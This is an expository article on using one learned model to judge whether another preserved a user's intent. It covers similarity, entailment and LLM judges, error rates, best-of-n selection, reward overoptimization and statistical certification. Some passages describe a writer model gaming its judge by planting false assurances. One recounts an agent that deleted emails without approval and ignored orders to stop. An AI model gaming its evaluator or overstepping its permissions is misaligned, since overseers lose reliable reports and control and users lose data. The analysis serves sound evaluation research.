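# Using one learned model to certify that another model preserved the user's intent

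## What it means for one model to certify another

Many computer systems first pass a person's words through a language model. The model may translate a message, summarize a long conversation, restate a theorem in a formal language or carry out an instruction. Any of these steps can change what the person asked for. Few people have time to compare the result with the original line by line, so developers often use a second trained model to make the comparison and return a score or a yes-or-no verdict.

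The *user* has something in mind and types a request. The *writer* is the model that turns the request into an output, and the *judge* is the learned model that decides whether the output preserved the user's intent. An output preserves intent if it asks for, states or does what the user meant, with nothing material added, dropped or changed.

Suppose a user types "cancel every meeting except the client's", and the writer condenses this to "cancel every meeting" before passing it to a calendar program. The program would then cancel the client's meeting too. Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through a user's accounts, to her inbox and told it to suggest deletions but "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the inbox was so large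 that it triggered compaction, and her instruction got lost. Compaction replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary so that the rest fits into the model's working text. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the summary left out the requirement to wait for her approval. The agent ignored her orders to stop, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to shut it down from the computer that hosted it. A judge checking the summary before the agent used it would have had to notice one missing instruction in a long text.

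### Similarity scores

The simplest judge turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that training has arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. With $u$ for the request and $v$ for the output, the judge accepts if

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\ \ge\ \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer picks. The ratio measures the angle between the two lists, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, and equals 1 when they point the same way. The two calendar requests share their verb, their object and their topic, so they would probably score high, and a threshold loose enough for ordinary paraphrases would probably let the bad one through.

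Embedding similarity can stay high even when the meaning is reversed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. For medical reports, *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can come out as highly similar, and recommends explicit rules for negation. A cut-off above 0.98 would catch the grant-funding reversal, but it would presumably also reject most harmless restyling. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a model rewrite users' messages in the voices of invented people. The average similarity to the original was 0.899, although an LLM judge passed 96.1% of the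 rewrites as keeping the request. *PersonaFactory* and *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* used different embedding models, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

A trained regression score replaces the fixed formula with one fitted to human ratings. The best-known example comes from translation. Say the writer puts the calendar request into German. *COMET* (2020) takes embeddings of the source $s$, the output $h$ and a human reference translation $r$, and joins them into

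$$x=[\,h;\ r;\ h\odot s;\ h\odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A small neural network $f$ maps $x$ to a score, and the judge accepts if $f(x)\ge\tau$. Quality estimation leaves out the reference. CometKiwi, which *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) describes, computes its score from $s$ and $h$ alone. With a reference, the model can set the German output beside a German sentence that still contains the exception. Without one it has to find the gap across two languages, and that is the usual situation in deployment, since anyone who already had a correct translation would not need the writer. In both versions the score predicts the rating that a human annotator would give the sentence as a whole. A fluent translation with one lost exception may therefore lose only a few points.

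### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. "Follows" is meant in the everyday sense. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) defines entailment in terms of meaning "as would typically be interpreted by people". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy", which gives no independent standard for a correct inference.

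One direction is not enough to show equal meaning, because a text entails many weaker ones. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) proposed testing both:

$$P(s \text{ entails } t)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad P(t \text{ entails } s)\ge\tau ,$$

with $s$ for the request and $t$ for the output. Turned into statements, the calendar texts become "every meeting except the client's is to go" and "every meeting is to go". The second does not follow from the first, so the two-way rule rejects the output, provided that the model's estimates are right. The reverse direction is less clear. If a reader takes the exception to mean only that the user gave no order about the client's meeting, the original does follow from the shortened version, and a judge that tested only whether the output entails the request would accept. If the reader takes it to mean "keep the client's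 meeting", the two contradict each other.

Shortening the request added a cancellation, so the original request does not entail the output. If the writer had instead dropped a second task, such as "and tell the attendees", the request would entail the output, but the output would no longer entail the request.

Developers do not always require entailment in both directions. *RAmBLA* (2024) lists a stricter rule that does, a looser one that also accepts entailment one way and "neutral" the other, and an average of the two scores. The looser rule can pass the calendar error. Developers must also choose a threshold, and *Detecting Statements in Text* (2024) reports that a uniform 0.5 works badly in practice. It instead tunes a separate threshold for each claim with the help of a human annotator. A judge of live requests can hardly do this, because most requests arrive only once.

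### LLM judges

A large language model can answer the question in words. The rule is then to accept if $J(s,t)=\text{Yes}$, where $J$ is the model together with its instructions. *FactCorrector* (2026) instructs the model to answer "No" whenever the candidate text adds or removes critical information, and includes a worked example in which "a red car" becomes "a car" and the right answer is "No". By that standard the lost exception is an easy case, at least when the two sentences stand alone.

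The result depends heavily on how the developer words the question. Doan and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.5 judge rewritten messages in two ways. When asked to pass or fail each rewrite on whether it still requested the same thing, with no new task or invented content, the model passed 96.6% of them. When asked to choose one of four labels, it labeled only 74.0% as the same request, 18.5% as having added content, 4.1% as having dropped content and 3.5% as having changed scope. On the pass-or-fail question, it passed 91.5% of the messages that it flagged with the four-way label. The result also depends on which model is the judge. Four judges that read the same 100 rewrites passed 68, 68, 83 and 93 of them.

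Part of this spread reflects real doubt about which changes are material. One user message asked for a poem about the cosmos that would also explore our place in it. The rewrite dropped the second part and added a comparison with phone-repair videos. Doan and colleagues regard the core request as intact, but the user might not. Two of the study's authors labelled 100 messages and agreed only moderately on whether the request had changed (Cohen's kappa 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The strict judge agreed equally well with one of them but less well with the other (0.41).

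*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds a back-translation check for mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. One model receives only the Lean statement and its definitions, without comments, and translates them into plain English. A second model compares that English with the original source and answers "faithful", "diverge" or "uncertain". The check passes if $J(s,B(t))=\text{faithful}$, where $B$ is the translator. Mei and Douglas also require a direct comparison of $s$ and $t$ to return "faithful".

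In the calendar case, the output might be a command to the calendar program. A translator that never received the request would describe the command as "deletes every event on the calendar", which makes the missing exception hard to overlook. Withholding the request matters because a model that had read it could add the exception on its own. But the translator is also a learned model, and a vague description can hide an error. In Mei and Douglas's main set-up, GPT-5.5 also gives both verdicts, so if it misreads the source, the mistake can pass twice.

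### The literal request and what the user meant

All these judges compare texts, and a text rarely contains everything its author meant. Two users might both type "cancel every meeting except the client's", when one wants to clear today and the other wants to clear the whole week. If the writer produces a command that clears today, it is right for the first user and wrong for the second, but the judge receives the same $s$ and $t$ both times and has no basis for different verdicts. More context helps, and Mei and Douglas give their judge a file of conditions stated earlier in the source, but only the user can resolve any ambiguity that remains.

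Sometimes the request itself is at fault. In one benchmark problem that Mei and Douglas examined, $f$ is any function that is holomorphic (smooth in the complex sense) around the unit disk, with the Taylor series $a_0+a_1z+a_2z^2+\cdots$ and $a_0\neq 0$. The claim is that a single constant $C$, the same for every $m$ and every point $z$ of the disk, satisfies

$$\left|\frac{a_0+a_1z+\cdots+a_mz^m}{a_0}-1\right|\le C\,|z|^{m+1}.$$

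This is false. For $f(z)=e^z$ and $m=1$ the left side is $|z|$, so $C$ would have to be at least $1/|z|$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0. A numerical test found this counterexample. The Lean version reproduced the false claim, and the LLM judges called it faithful. The judges were right about the literal meaning, though whoever wrote the problem presumably meant to state a true theorem.

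Other requests have almost no literal meaning to preserve. One message in Doan and colleagues' sample read "Prepositions of place". Any natural rewrite has to add something, and no judge can tell from those words whether the addition matches what the user intended.

### Verdicts and certificates

In mathematics and computer science, a certificate is evidence that a simple procedure can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, a small program called the kernel checks a Lean proof and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules of the logic. If the kernel is sound, an accepted theorem follows from its assumptions, whether a careful mathematician wrote the proof or a model found it by trying a million variants. A learned model's verdict lacks this guarantee. It is the output of a function fitted to examples, and the reason to trust it is its record on earlier cases, which may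 not resemble the present one.

The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement. Mei and Douglas describe a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by increasing real part. No list of all the zeros in that order exists, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. The proof compiled, and the direct judges and the back-translation check accepted the statement. The error became apparent only when another program replaced the conclusion with an arbitrary one and the proof still compiled.

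The same limit applies to the calendar. A short program can confirm that the client's meeting is still there after the command runs, but only if somebody has written that condition down. Writing it down means translating the user's words again, which is as error-prone as the first translation.

### Three uses and two error rates

People use judges to measure how good a writer is, to accept or reject individual outputs, and to supply a training reward. An error rate that is acceptable for one of these uses can be far too high for another.

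For measurement, let $\theta$ be the share of outputs that really preserve intent. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge accepts a right output and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, is $1-q_0$. The judge will on average accept a share

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

which generally differs from $\theta$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving for the true share, $\theta=(p+q_0-1)/(q_0+q_1-1)$, with $q_0$ and $q_1$ estimated from examples that humans have labelled. In their illustration the judge accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The raw pass rate then flatters writers whose true share is below 0.75 and understates better ones. At exactly 0.75 the two kinds of mistake cancel and the raw figure is correct, although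 the judge still lets through almost a third of the wrong outputs.

A gate gets no benefit from that cancellation, because each accepted output goes on to be used. What matters there is the *accepted-error rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-q_0)}{\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)} .$$

With the same judge, the accepted-error rate is 25% when half of the writer's outputs are right, 10% when three quarters are, and 1.7% when 95% are. A published accepted-error rate therefore depends on the writer as well as the judge, and it does not carry over to a different writer. It is also easy to confuse with the false-acceptance rate. The abstract of *Beyond LLM Judge* describes its measure as the fraction of incorrect statements accepted, which sounds like the false-acceptance rate, but the paper computes the accepted-error rate. On the paper's test set, GPT-5.5 accepted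 28 of 289 incorrect statements, a false-acceptance rate of 9.7%, and those 28 made up 15.7% of the 178 statements it accepted.

A high rate of agreement with humans establishes neither. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to filter paraphrases of test questions, keeping only those judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with the verification on 96.9–98.0% of pairs. That is reassuring for the paper's purpose, but a judge that accepted everything would reach 97% agreement on any sample in which 3% of the pairs were not equivalent.

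When the judge's score is used as a training reward, training pushes the writer towards any output that scores well, including the kinds of wrong output that the judge systematically accepts (its *blind spots*). A false-acceptance rate measured before training therefore describes outputs that the writer may no longer produce.

### Shared lineage

A writer and a judge may also be related. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of relatedness, which can also be applied to a writer and a judge. The closest is identity, where both are the same model. The next is inheritance, where a developer made either one by fine-tuning the other or by training it on the other's outputs. The loosest is membership of the same model family, with a common architecture and largely overlapping training data. The paper's experiments found that judges favoured related models,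 but the relation was between the judge and the model that generated the writer's training data. If the judge itself generated that data, the writer and judge are related by inheritance.

Lineage matters because a judge related to the writer may lack the same knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges' grades with experts' grades on answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. The study concerned correct answers, not preserved intent, but the same problem can arise with a request. If a user asks to "cancel the biweekly calls", meaning those held every second week, and the writer takes it to mean those held twice a week, a copy of the same model is likely to misread the request the same way and approve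 the result.

Doan and colleagues chose a judge from outside the writers' model families for this kind of reason. That precaution requires knowing the models' lineage, which outsiders often don't know because most developers of language models don't disclose their training data, as Li and colleagues note.

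## What an imperfect judge can guarantee in theory

Even a judge that has nothing in common with the writer lets some errors through. Suppose the writer preserves the user's intent in 80% of its outputs, and the judge accepts 95% of the right outputs and 15% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 800 are right, and the judge accepts 760 of them. It also accepts 30 of the 200 wrong ones. So 30 of the 790 accepted outputs, or about 3.8%, are wrong.

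As before, let $\theta$ be the share of right outputs, $q_1$ the chance that the judge accepts a right output and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. Write $e$ for the accepted-error rate. Dividing the wrong accepted outputs by the right accepted ones gives

$$\frac{e}{1-e}=\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1-q_0}{q_1}.$$

The first factor is the odds of an error before any check. The second depends on the judge and here is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so acceptance cuts the odds of an error to about a sixth of their earlier value.

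### Trying again after a rejection

A developer can have the writer produce a new draft whenever the judge rejects one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance that the user ends up with a right output after at most $N$ drafts:

$$\frac{\theta q_1}{p}\left(1-(1-p)^N\right),$$

where $p$ is the share of drafts that the judge accepts, 0.79 in the example. The bracket is the chance that the judge accepts at least one draft. It climbs from 79% with one draft to 99% with three. The fraction in front of it stays at 96.2% for every $N$, so retrying gets more users an answer but leaves the accepted-error rate at 3.8%.

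The formula holds for a single request, or for many equally hard ones. Suppose instead that the writer always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the other 20%. With one draft per request, the accepted-error rate is still 3.8%. But on a request the writer always fails, each retry carries another 15% chance that the judge accepts a wrong output. With up to ten drafts the accepted-error rate reaches about 17%, and with unlimited retries it reaches 20%, the same as with no judge. Real writers fall between these two cases, equally hard requests and all-or-nothing ones. In data that Iyengar analyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

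Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps if its mistakes are random, but can do harm if they are not. Suppose the judge accepts a quarter of the wrong outputs 60% of the time each, because they are plausible, and never accepts the rest. With a single verdict, it accepts 15% of wrong outputs, as before. With a majority of many verdicts, it accepts all the plausible ones, which is 25%, and the accepted-error rate rises from 3.8% to 5.9%. Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the share of accepted outputs that are right exactly when they increase the number of wrong outputs accepted by a larger factor than the number of right ones. Real LLM judges met this condition on mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

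### The best of many drafts

Many systems use the judge's score to choose among drafts. In *best-of-n* sampling, the writer produces $n$ drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that a share $\delta$ of drafts falls in a blind spot that earns the top score. The chance that none of the $n$ drafts falls there is $(1-\delta)^n$, so the winner comes from the blind spot with probability

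$$1-(1-\delta)^n .$$

For $\delta=1\%$, this probability is 1% with one draft, about 10% with ten, 63% with a hundred and 99% with five hundred. The judge's false-acceptance rate on ordinary drafts is the same in all four cases.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a standard formula that covers less extreme cases. Rank all possible drafts for a request by score, and let $u$ be a draft's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let $Q(u)$ be the share of right outputs among drafts at that position. The winner out of $n$ sits at position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so the chance that it is right is

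$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du .$$

As $n$ grows, the density piles up near $u=1$. With 64 drafts, almost half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores.

Suppose a judge ranks drafts very well except at the very top, so that a draft at percentile $u$ of its ranking is right with probability $Q(u)=u$ up to the 99th percentile and $Q(u)=0$ above it. A random draft is right 49% of the time. The top-ranked of nine or ten drafts is right 81% of the time, the highest rate for any number of drafts. The top-ranked of a hundred is right only 36% of the time, so the developer would do better to pick a draft at random.

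An ordinary test of the judge could easily miss this. Gui and colleagues prove that if two judges have the same $Q$ outside the top share $\delta$, their best-of-n results can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which is tiny until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. A test on a finite pool of drafts therefore cannot rule out a decline at larger $n$. For example, a blind spot that contains one draft in 10,000 would be absent from about 90% of test pools of 1,000 drafts, but it would supply the winner 63% of the time when the judge picks the best of 10,000.

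Only testing can show whether real judges have blind spots at the top of their range. Gui and colleagues ran tests on existing pools of answers, using several subjects and several *reward models*, which are judges that return a score and that developers train on comparisons between answers. Such failures were rare, and all occurred in code generation. Most of the pools held only 32 answers per question, so the tests provide little evidence about larger searches.

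### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into several forms, which need different remedies.

The *regressional* form needs nothing more than noise. Let the judge's score be $\hat X=X+Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ an independent error that averages zero. If both have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, then

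$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb E[X]+\left(\hat x-\mathbb E[X]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, a draft that scores four points above average is on average only two points better than average, because selecting for high scores favors lucky errors as well as good drafts. The score is too optimistic, but a higher score still means a better draft on average, so this effect alone never lowers quality.

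The *adversarial* form arises when the writer manipulates the judge. For instance, a writer might learn to add a claim that every condition of the request is still in place, because the judge tends to believe it. Best-of-n sampling from a fixed writer leaves $\delta$ unchanged as $n$ grows, whereas an adversarial writer raises $\delta$. If $\delta$ rises from 1% to 50%, the best of two drafts comes from the blind spot 75% of the time. With $\delta$ at 1%, it would take 138 drafts to reach the same risk.

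A third form, the *extremal*, lies between these two. The judge learned a pattern that holds for ordinary outputs, such as "longer answers are better", and optimization makes the outputs so long that the pattern no longer holds. Quality can then fall even without manipulation.

### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these effects using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated this "gold" model as the truth and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a writer against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored its output.

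To measure how much optimization had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the writer step by step towards outputs that score well. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The best-of-n formula passed a real test of prediction: Gao and colleagues settled on it after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it held up to $n=60{,}000$. On the scale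 of $d$ this is a shorter step than it sounds, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

They interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting regressional losses and $\beta$ as reflecting mostly extremal ones. Larger judges had smaller $\beta$, and more training data generally helped, although judges with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger writer started from a higher score but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing movement away from the original writer, a common precaution, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the judge should help more. If the constants stay the same and the distance $d$ is split evenly over $k$ rounds of training, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d\log k$, though the regressional losses remain.

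The formulas describe one family of models from 2022. The gold model is also a learned model, so the curves don't measure any gap between its preferences and what a person meant. Gao and colleagues did not expect their writers to be capable of adversarial manipulation, and warned that the curves might not hold for writers that were. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the writer on preference data without a separate reward model. That work measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so it did not test against human intent either.

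### When the decline is avoidable

In later theory, the decline depends on how common the judge's largest errors are. Gui and colleagues assume that true quality has an upper limit and that the judge adds an error independent of it. If the errors are Gaussian, very large ones are so rare that a very high score is good evidence of quality, and the quality of best-of-n keeps rising towards the limit. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score almost always comes from a large error, and quality eventually returns to that of a random draft. The return can be slow. In one simulation with mildly heavy tails, quality was still rising at 512 drafts, although the theory guarantees that it will eventually fall.

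The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. If the judge's errors vary more on bad outputs than on good ones, best-of-n selection can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are Gaussian. This happened in one simulation even though the judge's rank accuracy was 0.83.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out this case for outputs that are simply right or wrong. Let right outputs have Gaussian scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Best-of-n first improves and then declines if $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$. The highest-scoring wrong draft catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

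$$n^{\star}=e^{g^2/2},\qquad\text{with } g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

If the means are two points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct outputs and 1.5 for wrong ones, $n^{\star}$ is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong outputs is 1.75 instead, $n^{\star}$ drops to about 35. A developer who estimates the spread slightly wrong can therefore be off by a factor of nearly a hundred in the number of safe drafts.

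Yano and colleagues also show that going from one draft to two helps exactly when a right draft outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Tests of reward models commonly measure this pairwise accuracy, but we can infer little from it about what happens at large $n$. To decide when to stop adding drafts without human labels, Yano and colleagues propose splitting the scores into a high group and a low group and treating the high group as right. This rule fails when the judge has a blind spot, because the wrong outputs it misses would be in the high group.

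Better selection rules can also help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimistic selection, which marks down drafts whose scores are uncertain, can beat plain best-of-n in a setting with Gaussian outputs and a linear reward. No selection rule helps if the writer almost never produces a right draft. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) quantifies this by relating a sampling method's shortfall to the writer's coverage of good outputs and to the judge's trade-off between accepting wrong drafts and rejecting right ones.

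How hard can a developer safely optimize with a given amount of human feedback? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons that trained the judge and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The upper limit holds however cleverly the developer uses the comparisons. Beyond $K\approx\log M$, further optimization cannot add to the gain and may reduce it. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters the formula fitted well, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. The returns to more data are harsh: ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion.

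*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal about outcomes ends in catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. These theories agree that some amount of optimization against an imperfect judge can be beneficial, but finding that amount requires knowledge about the judge that can't be obtained from its scores.

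### Turning human labels into a guarantee

That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, usually from people who label a sample of outputs. With these labels, a developer can make a statistical claim about the share of wrong outputs. The claim covers the average over many requests and does not certify any single output.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the claim into a hypothesis test. The developer names a tolerable share $r$ of wrong outputs and starts from the assumption that the writer is at least that bad. If exactly a share $r$ is wrong, the judge will on average reject

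$$r'=(1-q_1)+(q_0+q_1-1)\,r$$

of all outputs. The developer estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a small set with human labels, runs the judge on a much larger set, and certifies the writer only if the rejected share falls below

$$r'-z\sqrt{\frac{r'(1-r')}{n_J}+\frac{r^2q_0(1-q_0)}{n_w}+\frac{(1-r)^2q_1(1-q_1)}{n_f}} .$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has evaluated, and $n_w$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the human-labeled set. $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of certifying a writer that should fail. The last two terms make the test stricter when there are few human labels.

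In the running example, 20% of outputs are wrong and the judge rejects 21%. Suppose the developer wants to certify that fewer than 25% are wrong, and the judge has evaluated 10,000 outputs. With 100 human labels in the expected proportions, the judge must reject fewer than 20.5% of outputs for the writer to pass, so the writer narrowly fails. With 400 labels, the limit rises to 22.7% and the writer passes. More verdicts from the judge would hardly change either limit, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

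The judge sometimes makes the test weaker than one based on the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their test is stronger, and the running example satisfies it. But if 95% of the writer's outputs are right and the developer wants to certify that fewer than 10% are wrong, the same judge fails the condition, and the developer should ignore its verdicts. The 5% risk is also approximate, and the approximation may be poor if the human-labeled set contains only a handful of wrong outputs.

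*Prediction-powered* estimation uses the same two sets of data without modelling the judge's errors. It takes the judge's average verdict on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge on the small one:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j),$$

where $s$ is the human verdict and $\tilde s$ the judge's, with 1 for "right". In the example the judge passes 79%, humans on average pass one percentage point more, and the estimate is 80%. The estimate is correct on average however biased the judge is, because the second term measures the bias and removes it. A poor judge merely makes the estimate less precise, and a version that gives the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight guards against that too.

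The judge's value is then the share of human labelling it saves, which is about $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between human and judge, when judge verdicts are plentiful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this to comparisons of translation systems, where the relevant correlation is between the human and metric score differences across systems. Even a metric whose differences correlate negatively with the human ones can save labels, because squaring removes the sign.

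Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method that treats the two sets of verdicts as random samples can do better. They also prove that if the judge is right no more often than the writer, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge saves at most half the labels, however many outputs it evaluates. In the running example, the judge is right 93% of the time and the writer 80%, and the saving is about 62%. If the writer improves to 95% while the judge's error rates stay the same, the saving falls to about 37%. In the paper's experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving stayed below half except when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

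Even a judge that often agrees with humans does not remove the need for labels. A judge that agrees with them on 85% of outputs may still overstate or understate the share of right outputs by 15 percentage points, and the error can differ from writer to writer. The limit of one half does not apply where checking is much easier than producing the output, or where a developer can train a specialized judge on abundant data. It may not apply to checking whether a summary kept a short instruction, but it probably does apply to checking a formal theorem.

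All these methods assume the human label is correct. This assumption is strong for intent, because two designers of Doan and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on whether a rewrite had changed the request. Feng and colleagues leave human disagreement as an open problem.

### After the writer has been optimized

The other crucial assumption is that the human-labelled outputs and the outputs under certification come from the same distribution. Feng and colleagues' test needs $q_0$ and $q_1$ to stay the same between calibration and use, and prediction-powered estimation needs the average difference between human and judge labels to stay the same. Optimizing the writer against the judge after calibration breaks this assumption in a predictable direction. The judge accepts a larger share of the wrong outputs, so $q_0$ falls.

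Suppose that training against the judge lowers the share of the writer's outputs that are right from 80% to 70% and raises the judge's false-acceptance rate from 15% to 60%. The judge now passes 84.5% of outputs. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 87%, and prediction-powered estimation with the old labels gives 85.5%. Both estimates show an improvement, although the true share fell. The judge rejects 15.5% of outputs, which is below the old limit of 22.7% in Feng and colleagues' test, so the test certifies that fewer than a quarter of outputs are wrong. In fact, 30% of all outputs are wrong, as are 21% of the accepted ones.

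This drift happens in practice, though the invented numbers are large. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained summarizing models against a fixed GPT-4 judge, and the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints.

Choosing the best of many drafts causes the same problem without any training, because the chosen drafts are not a random sample. Labels on random drafts therefore cannot calibrate the judge for the chosen ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the error rates vary between groups of outputs, but this is not enough if optimization also changes the outputs within each group.

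People can restore the guarantee by labeling a fresh random sample of what the system delivers after all training and selection. The guarantee then holds for that system and the mix of requests sampled. If the developer uses those labels to pick a better judge or train the writer further, the next certificate requires new labels.

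## Tests with planted changes of meaning

Human labels are expensive, and a random sample of a good writer's outputs may contain only a few errors. A tester can avoid both problems by planting errors. The tester takes two texts that mean the same, runs the judge on them, changes one thing in one of the texts, and runs the judge again. The change might insert a "not", alter a number, replace a name, swap who does what to whom, or delete a condition. Nobody has to label the result, because the tester already knows what is wrong with it.

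Many studies count the judge as successful whenever it scores the faithful version above the altered one, but that is not enough for a gate. If the faithful version scores 0.97 and the altered one 0.96, the ranking is right, but a gate with a threshold of 0.9 accepts both. A test also needs some harmless rewrites, because a judge that rejected every change would catch every planted error.

### One altered sentence in a long document

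Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, altered a single sentence in English Wikipedia articles and asked seven LLM judges to rate the similarity of the original and altered versions from 0 to 100. The judges were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight model Gemma 4. A program inserted "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name or date with another of the same type from elsewhere in the article. The altered sentence had zero to nine sentences on each side, taken from either the same article or an unrelated one. The test covered 4,200 combinations of judge, change, context and position, with at least 100 documents in each.

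All seven judges penalized negation most, replaced names less, and swaps of "and" and "or" least. When a one-sentence document was compared with its negation, mean scores ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma 4) to 52 (Sol). Scores rose as the amount of unchanged text increased. When one sentence was negated in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, compared with 16% for GPT-4o, an older model. A gate with a threshold of 90 would therefore accept almost all of these reversals if Sol were the judge.

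Sol's scores may be correct, because Sol was asked to rate overall similarity, and a document with 18 of 19 sentences intact is very similar to the original. But overall similarity is the wrong measure for certifying that a summary preserved the user's intent, since the summary can keep 18 instructions and reverse the 19th. The study also included no faithful paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether a higher threshold would separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

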